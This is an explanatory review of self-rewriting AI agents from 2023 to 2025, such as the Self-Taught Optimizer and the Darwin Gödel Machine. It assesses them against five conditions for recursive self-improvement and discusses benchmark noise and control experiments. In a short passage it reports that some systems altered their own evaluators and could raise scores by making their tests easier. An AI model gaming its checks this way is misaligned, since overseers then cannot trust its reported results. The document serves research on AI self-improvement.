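# Self-rewriting AI agents from 2023 to 2025, judged against the conditions for recursive self-improvement

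## What these agents rewrite, and where the idea of recursive self-improvement comes from

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself in ways that make it better at making further changes to itself. The idea dates from the 1960s and was theoretical for most of its history. Between 2023 and 2025, research groups built five systems that tested a restricted version of it: the Self-Taught Optimizer, Meta Agent Search, Gödel Agent, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each uses a language model to write or rewrite the program that surrounds the model. Whether this amounts to recursive self-improvement depends on which part of the program changes and what the change leads to. Both can be checked against five conditions: meta-level change, persistence, generality, autonomy and sustained returns.

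### Language models and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network that continues the text it is given. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Researchers usually access the strongest models through a program of their own, which sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. This exchange doesn't change the weights, and the model keeps no memory of it, so for a second request to build on the first, the program has to send the first one again. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a "stateless inference engine" for this reason.

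On its own, such a model can describe how to repair software but cannot open the file. The scaffold is the program around the model that lets it act, and it consists of prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Many recent papers call it a harness. In a typical coding agent, the scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model outputs a call to one of the tools, for instance to run the project's tests. The scaffold runs the tests, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the time or money runs out.

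Ren and colleagues represent an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The agent's behavior depends on both, so changing Σ can raise its score without a change to θ. A fixed model is one whose weights do not change during an experiment.

For example, suppose a file of 1,000 lines has a mistake in one line, and the scaffold's only editing tool overwrites whole files. To correct the mistake, the model has to write out all 1,000 lines, which is slow, costs money for every word, and could introduce errors into the other 999. With a tool that swaps one string of text for another, the model supplies only the old line and the new one. More of its attempts then produce a working file, even though its programming ability hasn't changed.

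Two of the five systems changed their own editing tools in roughly the same way, moving from replacing whole files to editing parts of them. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that could at first only overwrite files and soon wrote itself tools that work with diffs (lists of changed lines) and line ranges. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from an agent that viewed and replaced entire files, and its search arrived at viewing by line and editing by string replacement.

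A scaffold can help a model by giving it better tools, putting more relevant text in front of it, or letting it try a task several times and pick the best attempt. Together, these changes can have a large effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) compares public results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of them with an early scaffold that looked up relevant text and pasted it into the prompt, and 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. These were the worst and best results on a leaderboard, so they show the range human engineers had found, not the gain to expect from any one change. Because scaffolds can affect scores this much, the maintainers of SWE-bench, the parent benchmark, compare models by running them all in the same minimal scaffold, a simple loop with access to a command line.

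Scaffolds still matter for more capable models. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a memory layer to the scaffold and then refined it. The layer contained stored skills, a record of progress, rules for when to fetch a skill, and checks on whether a step had succeeded. On the retail part of τ²-Bench, which tests dialogues with tool use, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3% to 76.1%, without changes to either model's weights.

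### Answers, task agents and improvers

"Self-improvement" can refer to quite different things, and much of the disagreement over these systems comes from running them together.

A program can improve a model's answer to a mathematics problem by prompting the model to criticize its solution and then correct it. This doesn't change the program, so it is no better at solving the next problem.

A program can also improve a task agent, the part of a system that solves the benchmark tasks. A better editing tool or prompt stays in the scaffold and helps with every later task of the same kind. The improver, the part of the system that proposes and writes changes to a program, can work on a task agent for a hundred rounds without getting any better at making those changes.

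Finally, a program can improve the improver. A better improver may find changes that the old one would have missed, including further changes to itself. The word "recursive" refers to this possibility.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, put the difference into two formulas. Let π be the policy, meaning the way the task agent goes about its tasks, let r be the score it earns, and let I be the learning algorithm that changes it. In earlier methods of automatic agent design,

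πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ).

The algorithm takes the current policy and its score and returns the next policy. It has no time index, because it never changes. In Gödel Agent,

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g),

where g is the goal. The algorithm is now one of its own inputs and one of its own outputs.

A coding agent can both do the tasks and rewrite the agent that does them, because rewriting an agent's source code is itself a programming task. Robeyns and colleagues do not count the method in Hu, Lu and Clune's *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) as self-improving, because its "meta agent" writes the agents that do the tasks and never rewrites itself. The attraction of combining the two roles, they write, is that gains in coding ability may feed into later rounds, "hopefully compounding".

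A change can help an agent with benchmark tasks without improving its ability to write the next change, and can even harm that ability. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) notes that, in its own system, an improver that does better on ordinary tasks is not necessarily better at optimizing itself.

### Good's argument

The usual starting point for the idea of recursive self-improvement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

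By definition, the machine in this argument is already better than every human designer, so the argument does not show that a weaker machine could reach that level by improving itself. The argument also depends on the improvements not shrinking from one generation to the next. If each generation is harder to improve than the one before, the machines can keep getting better and still level off.

Good offered no method for a program to rewrite itself, and much of his paper concerns how the human brain represents meaning and memory, which he thought relevant to building such a machine. Programs that altered their own methods came later. EURISKO, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could modify and test. Its success depended heavily on a human user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive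 rules. Ren and colleagues take this criticism from a 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also co-wrote their survey.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) later gave the idea of a self-rewriting program a precise mathematical form. It describes a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

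The machine begins with a program that has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and need not be very good. The other is a proof searcher. The program also contains a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, whatever is known about the environment, the initial program itself, and a utility function. In the standard case utility is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life at T:

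u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

The proof searcher systematically generates pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof, looking for a proof that carrying out the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program unchanged. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

The comparison with "leaving the program as it is" is strict because an unchanged program would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. The utility of waiting includes that prospect, so a proof in favour of the present rewrite also shows that waiting for another would have lower utility. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The rewritten program can go on changing itself, including the part that makes improvements, and the proof must account for these later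 changes because they affect future rewards.

Proofs of this kind are sometimes easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the machine can prove the change worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly, because the proof only has to show which is higher.

In other cases no proof exists. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over some rewrites that would have helped. A machine with limited time and memory also misses every rewrite whose proof it cannot find with those resources. Schmidhuber was not troubled by the theoretical restriction, arguing that humans cannot do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful.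 But engineers routinely adopt changes without proof, by trying them out.

### From proofs to benchmarks

To prove that a new prompt or tool raises the expected utility of an agent that uses a language model, one would need axioms that formally describe how a network with billions of weights responds to the texts the agent might send it, and which tasks the agent will meet. Nobody has such a description. Zhang and colleagues consider these proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. They point out that even a seemingly obvious improvement to a coding agent, such as adding a tool for running tests, may work in one set-up but confuse the agent in another.

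The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces the proof with an experiment. It makes the change, runs the new agent on a benchmark and records the score. Zhang and colleagues compare this to biological evolution, in which nothing verifies a mutation in advance. The other four systems also evaluate changes by measured results.

Replacing the proof with a benchmark score makes self-rewriting feasible but gives up most of what the proof guaranteed. A Gödel machine's proof covers the rest of the machine's life, including its future changes to itself. A benchmark score measures only how well the agent does a limited set of tasks, and it varies from run to run because the model's output is partly random. Zhang and colleagues therefore state as a key assumption that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify. This is plausible for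 a coding agent, since rewriting its own code is coding, but it is an empirical claim that a rising benchmark score does not by itself confirm.

These agents also lose the guarantee of global optimality. A system that always builds on its best-scoring version so far can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even though a quite different design would do better. Zhang and colleagues respond by keeping an archive of earlier agents and their scores, so that the search can return to an older, weaker agent and develop it in another direction.

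### The five systems and two of their benchmarks

In order of publication, the systems are:

- The Self-Taught Optimizer (October 2023), by Zelikman and colleagues, begins with a short program that asks a model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the best one, and then applies that program to its own code.
- Meta Agent Search (August 2024), by Hu and colleagues, has a meta agent write new task agents in code, test them and add them to an archive that informs its next designs.
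- Gödel Agent (October 2024), by Yin and colleagues, reads and rewrites its own code in the computer's memory while it is running, including the code that decides on the changes.
- The Self-Improving Coding Agent (April 2025), by Robeyns and colleagues, picks the best agent so far in each round and has it edit the agent's own codebase.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025), by Zhang and colleagues, grows an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and gives even weak agents some chance of becoming parents.

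All five work with fixed models. Zelikman and colleagues say this is why their system "is not full recursive self-improvement", although their title includes the phrase "recursively self-improving". Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce a new model, but left this to future work because of the computing it would take.

Both systems from 2025 have reported scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has since stopped recommending this benchmark, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its 500 tasks come from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects, and professional developers screened them for clear descriptions and fair tests. An agent receives the report and the project's code, and succeeds if its edit passes hidden tests. Some of these tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check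 that the rest of the software still works.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was also tested on Polyglot. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, this benchmark contains 225 of the most challenging C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust exercises from Exercism, a website for learning to program. Under the standard rules, a model has two attempts at each exercise and receives the unit test results if the first attempt fails.

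A SWE-bench task may require edits to several files, while a Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing a solution from scratch in one. Zhang and colleagues also chose Polyglot because it is less widely known, so models are less likely to have seen its exercises in training. The benchmark also let them compare their agent with Aider, an open-source coding agent that its human developers had been testing and refining on Polyglot for a year.

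## Five conditions and how to test for each

An agent that rewrites its own code can still fall short of recursive self-improvement. It may lose each change at the end of a round, or get better only at the tasks it practised on, or gain no more than an unchanging improver would have gained in the same time. Five conditions separate these cases:

- Meta-level change: the system changes the improver itself, and not only the task agent.
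- Persistence: the system keeps a change, and later rounds build on it.
- Generality: gains hold on tasks, domains and models that the search did not use.
- Autonomy: the system, and not its designers, chooses what to change, what to keep and how to judge it.
- Sustained returns: later rounds keep yielding gains because earlier rounds made the improver better.

Each condition can receive one of four verdicts.

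| Condition | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | The system rewrote its improver, and the new version wrote later changes | Only a small part of the improver could change, or did | The improver was the same in the last round as in the first | The authors do not report which code changed |
| Persistence | Later rounds started from versions that earlier rounds produced | Changes lasted for part of the run, or disappeared when the program stopped | Every round started from the original program | The authors do not report where each round started |
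| Generality | Gains held on unused tasks, in another domain and with another model | Gains held in some of these tests, or shrank greatly | Gains disappeared outside the search tasks | All scores come from tasks that guided the search |
| Autonomy | The system chose the changes, the versions to keep and the way to judge them | The system chose the changes, and its designers fixed the rest | People chose or wrote the changes | The authors do not report what people did during the run |
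| Sustained returns | Over several rounds, later improvers gained more than the first one from the same starting agent and budget | A run with a changing improver beat a fixed-improver control, or a later improver won a single same-start comparison | A precise comparison found no advantage | There is only a rising score, or a comparison too noisy to decide |

A system's code and logs are usually enough to settle meta-level change, persistence and autonomy. Generality and sustained returns need experiments designed to test them. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) audits 114 studies of self-improvement loops, 90 of which describe their own system as recursively self-improving. It recommends reporting an inconclusive test as a test, so a "not tested" verdict should mention any comparison that was run but proved inconclusive.

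### Borderline cases

To test for meta-level change, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* suggests checking whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is produced. This is hard to judge when the improver's code never changes but its proposals do, because it reads a growing archive. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) has a definition loose enough to include this case, since it accepts changes to the improver's "effective search space". The stricter reading treats the archive as an input and the improver as unchanged. Under the looser definition, almost any search with a memory would qualify, including an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

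A separate set of test tasks is not enough to establish generality, because the test becomes part of the search if researchers use its scores to decide which version to report. Chen and colleagues found that 81 of the 90 studies reported some evaluation beyond the development tasks, but only 54 used tasks that had played no part in any choice. Gains on held-out tasks can be real but much smaller than gains on the search tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting coding agent from 2026, rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, while the resulting scaffold gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out sets of software repair tasks.

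*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) groups the parts of autonomy under "loop closure", meaning how far a system generates its own tasks, obtains feedback, proposes and selects updates, and applies them without outside help. A sceptic in Der Spiegel (2026) argues that current AI development does not count as recursive self-improvement because humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

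Human work between runs is easy to miss. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics project in which people made about two repairs to the scaffold for every skill change the system accepted, and the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) had an agent rewrite the instructions it used to control a simulated robot arm. They revised the improvement procedure themselves between runs, and openly counted those revisions as their own design work rather than as self-improvement by the system.

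Full autonomy makes the other conditions harder to check, because a system that writes its own tests can raise its score by making the tests easier. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, and 8 of these reported no fixed outside reference for checking the changes. Even a fully autonomous system needs an external test it cannot alter.

### The update equations

Yin and colleagues use I for a fixed improver and Iₜ for a self-referential one, whose inputs and outputs include the improver itself. Their self-referential equation allows the improver to change but doesn't require it to. A system satisfies the equation even if its improver stays the same in every round (Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ) or gets worse.

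All five systems keep the weights θ fixed and change only the scaffold Σ, so in the notation of Ren and colleagues the agent in round t is (θ, Σₜ). The task agent's policy π and the improver are both programs inside Σ, and both send requests to a fixed model. Adding θ to the self-referential equation, with r for the score and g for the goal, makes this visible:

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g; θ).

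A rewrite can change which requests the improver sends, how many it sends and what it does with the replies, but not the model that produces them. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, π and I are the same program, so a new editing tool changes both. In Meta Agent Search they are separate programs, and only π changes.

Sustained returns need one more quantity. Let G(s, I) be the average gain, measured on fresh tasks, when improver I works on agent s for one round with a set budget. A later improver is better than an earlier one at s if

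G(s, I_later) > G(s, I_earlier),

with the same agent s on both sides. Neither update equation implies this.

### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose an improver proposes ten edits to a program each round, tests them and keeps the best, but never gets better at proposing edits. The program's score can still rise for many rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's repaired version, and the program still has faults the improver can find.

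A fixed-improver control shows how much of a gain this explains. Researchers run the search twice, with the same starting agent, model, tasks, budget and number of rounds. In one run the improver changes during the search, while in the control the original improver writes every change. The invented figures below give the true success rate, in percent, after each round for the control and for two possible outcomes of the other run.

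| Round | Fixed improver | Changing improver, gains continue | Changing improver, gains accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 34 | 36 | 38 |
| 3 | 38 | 43 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 49 | 64 |

The agents in all three columns gain 8 points in the first round because they start with the same improver. The control eventually doubles its starting rate without any recursion. The agent in the middle column gains 29 points in total but ends only 9 points above the control, and that difference is the benefit of letting the improver change. Readers couldn't calculate this benefit from a paper that reported only the rise from 20% to 49%.

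Zhang and colleagues ran controls of this kind on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The comparison is fair only if the budgets match, and Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that two searches with equal numbers of candidates can still use different amounts of resources to run the model and check the results.

The control leaves one ambiguity because, after the first round, the two runs are working on different agents, and one agent may be easier to improve than the other. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both score zero. Any improver raises the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If researchers observe an early improver only on the first agent and a late improver only on the second, the late one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

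The remedy is to start both improvers from the same agent, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. In the invented example, researchers would let the original improver and the improver from round 4 each work for one round on a copy of the original 20% agent. If the original improver gained 8 points and the later one gained 12, that would show the later improver was better at that starting point. For a coding agent that edits itself, researchers would have the latest version edit the first version's code.

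Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 started an earlier and a later improver from the same point and gave them equal budgets. The Self-Taught Optimizer is one of the 4.

### Gains that continue and gains that accelerate

In the middle column of the invented example, the agent gains 8, 8, 7 and 6 points in successive rounds. In the last column, it gains 8, 10, 12 and 14. Both patterns can meet the condition of sustained returns, provided that the gains come from a better improver, but Good's intelligence explosion requires a pattern closer to the second.

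In a simple model, the first round of improvement gains d points, and each later round gains k times as much as the one before. If k is below 1, the total cannot exceed d/(1 − k). With d = 8, the limit is 16 points when k = 0.5 and 32 when k = 0.75. A better improver can therefore double the eventual total while progress still levels off. Each round adds more than the last only when k exceeds 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a related threshold in its model of AI research as a whole, where self-amplifying improvement begins when the system crosses a stability boundary, not at any particular level of intelligence.

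*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports measured gains that continued without accelerating. Its system first produced an improved version of itself. The original improver and one that the system had since rewritten then worked on separate copies of that version with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one 7.2. Three rounds later, the gains per round had fallen to 0.7 and 1.4. On average, each gain was about 0.52 times the previous one with the original improver and 0.58 times with the rewritten one, so both values of k were well below 1. Over five rounds, the totals were 20.7 and 26.2 points. Liu and colleagues note that the matched budget does not include rewriting the improver.

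An improver may still be getting better as its gains shrink, because a success rate cannot go above 100% and the tasks that remain unsolved tend to be the hard ones. Gains can also grow without the improver changing, if it happens to reach an agent that is unusually easy to improve. To claim acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the same-start comparison over several rounds and find a growing advantage.

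### Sampling error and the best of many

If an agent solves each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks, its score on n tasks has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.5 and n = 50, the standard error is 0.071. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, either way, so an agent that scores 50% could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. For the difference between two such agents, the interval extends about 20 points either way. With 500 tasks, the margins fall to about 4 points for one agent and 6 for a difference.

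At these rates, the 9-point advantage in the invented example would be smaller than the margin of error on 50 tasks. Reducing that margin to 9 points would take about 230 tasks per agent. The margin covers only scoring error. Two searches from the same start can also produce different results by chance, so researchers need to repeat the entire search. That is expensive, and only 20 of the 90 studies reported two or more repeats with results measured outside the development tasks.

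Choosing the best of many scores adds a bias. Suppose a search creates 15 agents, all equally good, each with a true rate of 40%, and tests each of them on 50 tasks. Their scores scatter around 40% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The highest of 15 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is

40 + 1.74 × 6.9 ≈ 52%.

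The search would show a gain of 12 points even though no agent was better than the rest. The bias grows with the number of agents, and with 100 instead of 15, the expected top score is about 57%. A fresh test of the winner removes the bias, so its expected score returns to 40%. The estimates of the gain and the top score are somewhat too high if all the agents reliably solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, because their scores then vary less.

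Athanor, an automated system for research on model training, provides direct evidence of the effect. Its developers retested 23 of its best-scoring candidates, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

The number of accepted changes can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that replaces its current agent whenever a proposal scores higher. They calculate that it would accept 4.2 of 99 proposals on average if none were really better and the errors were independent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one research agent rewrites another. The main run accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and two further runs accepted two and four. These counts would not be surprising even if nothing had improved. The better evidence of improvement is that the rewritten agent beat its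 starting version on four benchmarks that had no influence on the search.

### Other published lists

The five conditions are one reasonable choice, and other authors draw the lines elsewhere. The closest comparison is Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*. They use "MetaAI" as a working term for development in which humans supply the first design and AI expands it, and they set four conditions for what they call recursive self-design:

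- an inspectable target system, meaning an AI system whose code, prompts or tools are open to modification;
- a meta-level modifier, an AI-driven process that proposes changes to the target;
- feedback-directed selection, in which results on an external task influence which versions survive;
- recursive continuation, in which surviving versions can be the starting point for later rounds.

They give the Darwin Gödel Machine "full" on all four and Gödel Agent "partial" on all four. The Self-Taught Optimizer gets "full" for selection and "partial" for continuation. It also gets "partial" for its target, because only the improver program is editable. They mention Meta Agent Search as related evidence without scoring it and don't discuss the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

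These four conditions are easier to meet than the five because none of them requires the improver to change. Recursive continuation is close to persistence, and the modifier and selection conditions cover parts of autonomy. Meta Agent Search arguably satisfies all four, since its meta agent writes task agents in code, tests them and draws on earlier ones, but the meta agent itself does not change. The paper's formula doesn't require the improver to change either. It gives the next design as Sₜ₊₁ = Ψ(Sₜ, Rₜ, Cₜ), where R is feedback and C is a set of constraints, and the rule Ψ has no time index.

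The list also has no condition for generality or sustained returns, though Li and colleagues discuss evidence on both for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They acknowledge that humans wrote that system's benchmarks and retention rules and that its outer search loop never changes. These limits count against autonomy under the five conditions, but the four verdicts of "full" do not reflect them. The verdicts are qualitative readings of published work. Li and colleagues did not rerun any of the systems, and they report no completed run of the small test protocol they propose.

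Their list usefully separates strong changes from weak ones. They regard a new retry count as weak evidence of self-design and a new editing tool as stronger evidence, because the tool changes how the agent handles its tasks. The five conditions rely on measured effects rather than on the kind of change.

Srikanth and colleagues use an even looser definition. They apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any loop in which each accepted rewrite of the agent's code becomes the version that the next round edits. This definition requires only persistence, and during their main run the agent that wrote the changes stayed fixed.

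Yang and Xu use a stricter scale, which Zhou and colleagues developed for robots and other physical systems. It runs from L0, no lasting change without human help, to L5, recursive gain that an independent evaluator has verified. At L5, each updated improvement procedure must produce a better system than the previous procedure did from the same start, experience and budget. Yang and Xu's own agent, built on a fixed model, passed 18 to 42 more of 99 held-out trials than its starting version. One change to the improvement procedure passed its tests, but three runs per version were not enough to show that it helped. The scale also requires safety rules that the improving system cannot change. The five conditions don't cover safety, so a system could meet all of them and still be dangerous.

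*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses a four-level rubric with a verified improver gain at the top. It describes autonomy separately, because a system can run without human help and never change its improver, or change its improver under close supervision. The five conditions are unranked for the same reason. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) define each of their claims by the comparison that would establish it. They find studies that support better behaviour, better later learning and better learning procedures, but none among the physical systems they reviewed that isolates a gain due to recursion.

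### Whether a system with a fixed model can qualify

None of these lists settles the objection that a system which never changes its model cannot improve itself in the sense that matters. Usage has become looser, and *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that, for software agents, the term now covers loops that improve something outside a frozen model. But usage can change for poor reasons, and Zelikman and colleagues declined the full label for their own system because it does not change its model.

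The case against starts from the role of θ in the update equation. The same model reads the code, diagnoses the fault and writes the repair in every round. A new scaffold can improve the agent's performance, but for any given model and computing budget there is a best possible scaffold, and rewriting cannot take the agent past it. Good's argument was about machines whose intelligence increases. With a fixed model, the gains may amount to what *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls "a widening toolbox of verified procedures", while the model that uses the tools becomes no more capable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that advances AI research and development, including network architectures, training methods and chips, and rewriting a scaffold is a small part of that work.

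Those who would include fixed-model systems reply that a system is recursive if a change to the improver leads to better changes later, whatever the improver consists of. Scientists, too, get better at research with the same brains, by acquiring better methods and instruments. Li and colleagues do not require a system to rewrite its weights, provided that the scaffold makes a material difference to how the model works, as it often does. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed while an agent rewrote its own code, and the agent's score on 60 software repair tasks rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. No task scores guided the rewriting, so the rise cannot come from picking the luckiest of many candidates.

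The two sides mostly disagree about how far such a loop can go. Even if the eventual gains are limited, an early change can still make later ones better, and a fixed-improver control can detect this whether or not the weights change. Requiring the weights to change would also give all five systems the same verdict and hide the differences between them. A fixed-model system can therefore reasonably qualify, though its returns should be expected to shrink as it approaches the best scaffold for its model. Evidence from 2026 bears on how soon that happens.

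## October 2023: the Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), the earliest and simplest of the five systems, is a short Python program that improves other code and then itself. Zelikman and colleagues, most of whom were then at Microsoft Research, ran it mainly with GPT-4.

### The algorithm

STOP works on tasks that a computer can score. A task is a pair (u, s), where s is a starting solution, written as the text of a program, and u is a utility function that gives any such text a number. An improver I takes a task and a language model L and returns a new solution,

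s′ = I(u, s, L),

ideally one with a much higher utility.

The improver receives the utility both as a function it can call to score a candidate and as text, usually the function's source code, which it pastes into the prompt to show the model what earns a high score. The text also includes the limits on running time and on the number of calls. Zelikman and colleagues first put these limits in the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver left them out. When the researchers described the utility in plain English instead of code, GPT-4 proposed fewer substantial changes.

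People wrote the first improver, I₀, called the seed. Its prompt contains the starting solution, the utility's source code, and instructions to propose a "novel and non-trivial" improvement, first as an idea and then as code. The seed sends several copies of this prompt in one batch and gets different replies. It extracts the code from each reply, scores it with u, and returns the highest scorer. It never compares these candidates with the starting solution, so if all of them are worse, it still returns one of them.

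Improving an improver requires a score for improvers. STOP uses the meta-utility, which is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set D of ordinary "downstream" tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

The meta-utility also takes the text of a program and returns a number, so an improver can use it like any other utility function. It can likewise treat its own code as a starting solution. This gives the rule for self-application:

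Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Iₜ₋₁ appears twice on the right, once as the running program and once as the text it is working on. The researchers set the number of rounds in advance.

In round 1, the seed runs with its own source code as the starting solution. It sends GPT-4 a batch of identical prompts, each containing that code and a description of the meta-utility, and GPT-4 returns several rewritten improvers. STOP scores each one by running it on the downstream task. The candidate prompts GPT-4 for several programs that perform the task and returns one, which the utility function scores. Because GPT-4's replies vary, STOP does this five times for each candidate and averages the scores. The candidate with the highest average becomes I₁. In round 2, I₁ replaces the seed and uses its own search method to find I₂.

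STOP uses the programs written for the downstream task only to score the improvers. It has no lasting task agent, and only the improver changes from round to round.

### What GPT-4 wrote

Many of GPT-4's proposals were standard search methods from computer science. The most common was beam search, which keeps several good candidates and develops each one. GPT-4 also proposed simulated annealing, which accepts some worse candidates early on to avoid getting stuck, and genetic algorithms, which mutate and combine candidates. Many of the genetic algorithms could not have worked, because they mutated programs by changing random characters.

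Zelikman and colleagues print one improver that emerged after ten rounds. It keeps a list of the three best solutions and stops after three failures in a row. As the budget runs out, it lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. In some attempts, at first one in ten, it doubles the temperature to explore more unusual ideas. It explores more often if exploration accounts for a larger share of the improvements. The falling temperature appeared in the first round, early stopping in the second and the exploration phases in the seventh.

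The paper describes this program as balancing known good solutions against new ones, but the printed code writes its prompt only once, before the search begins. Every request therefore contains the original solution instead of one of the three best so far, and the program can't build on what it has found. In effect, it draws samples at different temperatures and keeps the best, which is a more elaborate form of what the seed already did. The code also divides by zero if none of its first attempts beats the starting solution. Selecting programs by score can let such faults through if they rarely affect results on the task used for scoring.

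According to Zelikman and colleagues, the proposals generally became less ambitious in later rounds. Most refined an existing method, for example by adding a cache or a new temperature schedule. This pattern would fit with diminishing returns, but it is an impression from reading the code, not a measurement.

### The parity experiment

The main experiment used a task called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of 10 bits, and its label shows whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions is odd or even. A program receives 100 examples, about 5% of them mislabelled, and has to predict the labels of 20 new strings, where guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

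Researchers believe the problem is intractable for long strings, but 10 bits have only 1,024 possible subsets, and a program can try them all. The right subset matches about 95 of the 100 labels, while a wrong one typically matches about half. A nearly perfect solution is therefore easy to write, and the score depends largely on how often an improver obtains a working program and selects it. The seed did worse with GPT-4 (61%) than with the weaker GPT-3.5 (65%). Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more complicated solutions, some of which ran out of time. One trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data.

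The researchers ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested the improvers on 50 new instances of the problem. The average score rose over rounds 1 to 3, though scores in individual runs did not necessarily rise in every round. The paper plots these averages and gives an exact figure only for the seed improver, 61%.

The 2024 version of the paper added two baselines, which the researchers ran ten times each. The first attempts one improvement and never calls the utility function. It averaged 57.7%, or 49.6% counting the runs that ended in an error. The second is a greedy program that makes as many calls as the rules permit, takes the best result and repeats until the budget is gone. It scored 64.2%, with a margin of 0.9 points.

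The greedy program is the more demanding comparison because the seed uses so little of its budget. Under the meta-utility description printed in the paper, an improver may call the model six times and receive up to six replies per call, but the seed makes only one call. An improver can therefore beat the seed just by making more calls, which is how the greedy program gained about three points without any self-improvement. Only a score above the greedy program's 64.2% would suggest that STOP had found something better than making more calls.

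Neither baseline tests the recursion. For that, the seed would have to write every new version of the improver:

Iₜ = I₀(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

This fixed-improver control differs from STOP's rule by one symbol, but neither the main text nor the appendices include results for it. The closest comparison is the greedy program, which applies an unchanging method repeatedly, but to the parity solution rather than to the improver. Without the control, the rise over three rounds could have come from giving the seed's original method three chances to find a better program. Others have since run such a control on coding agents. In *SelfSearch* (2026), for example, keeping the improver fixed lowered average success by 1.7 points with one model and 2.9 with another.

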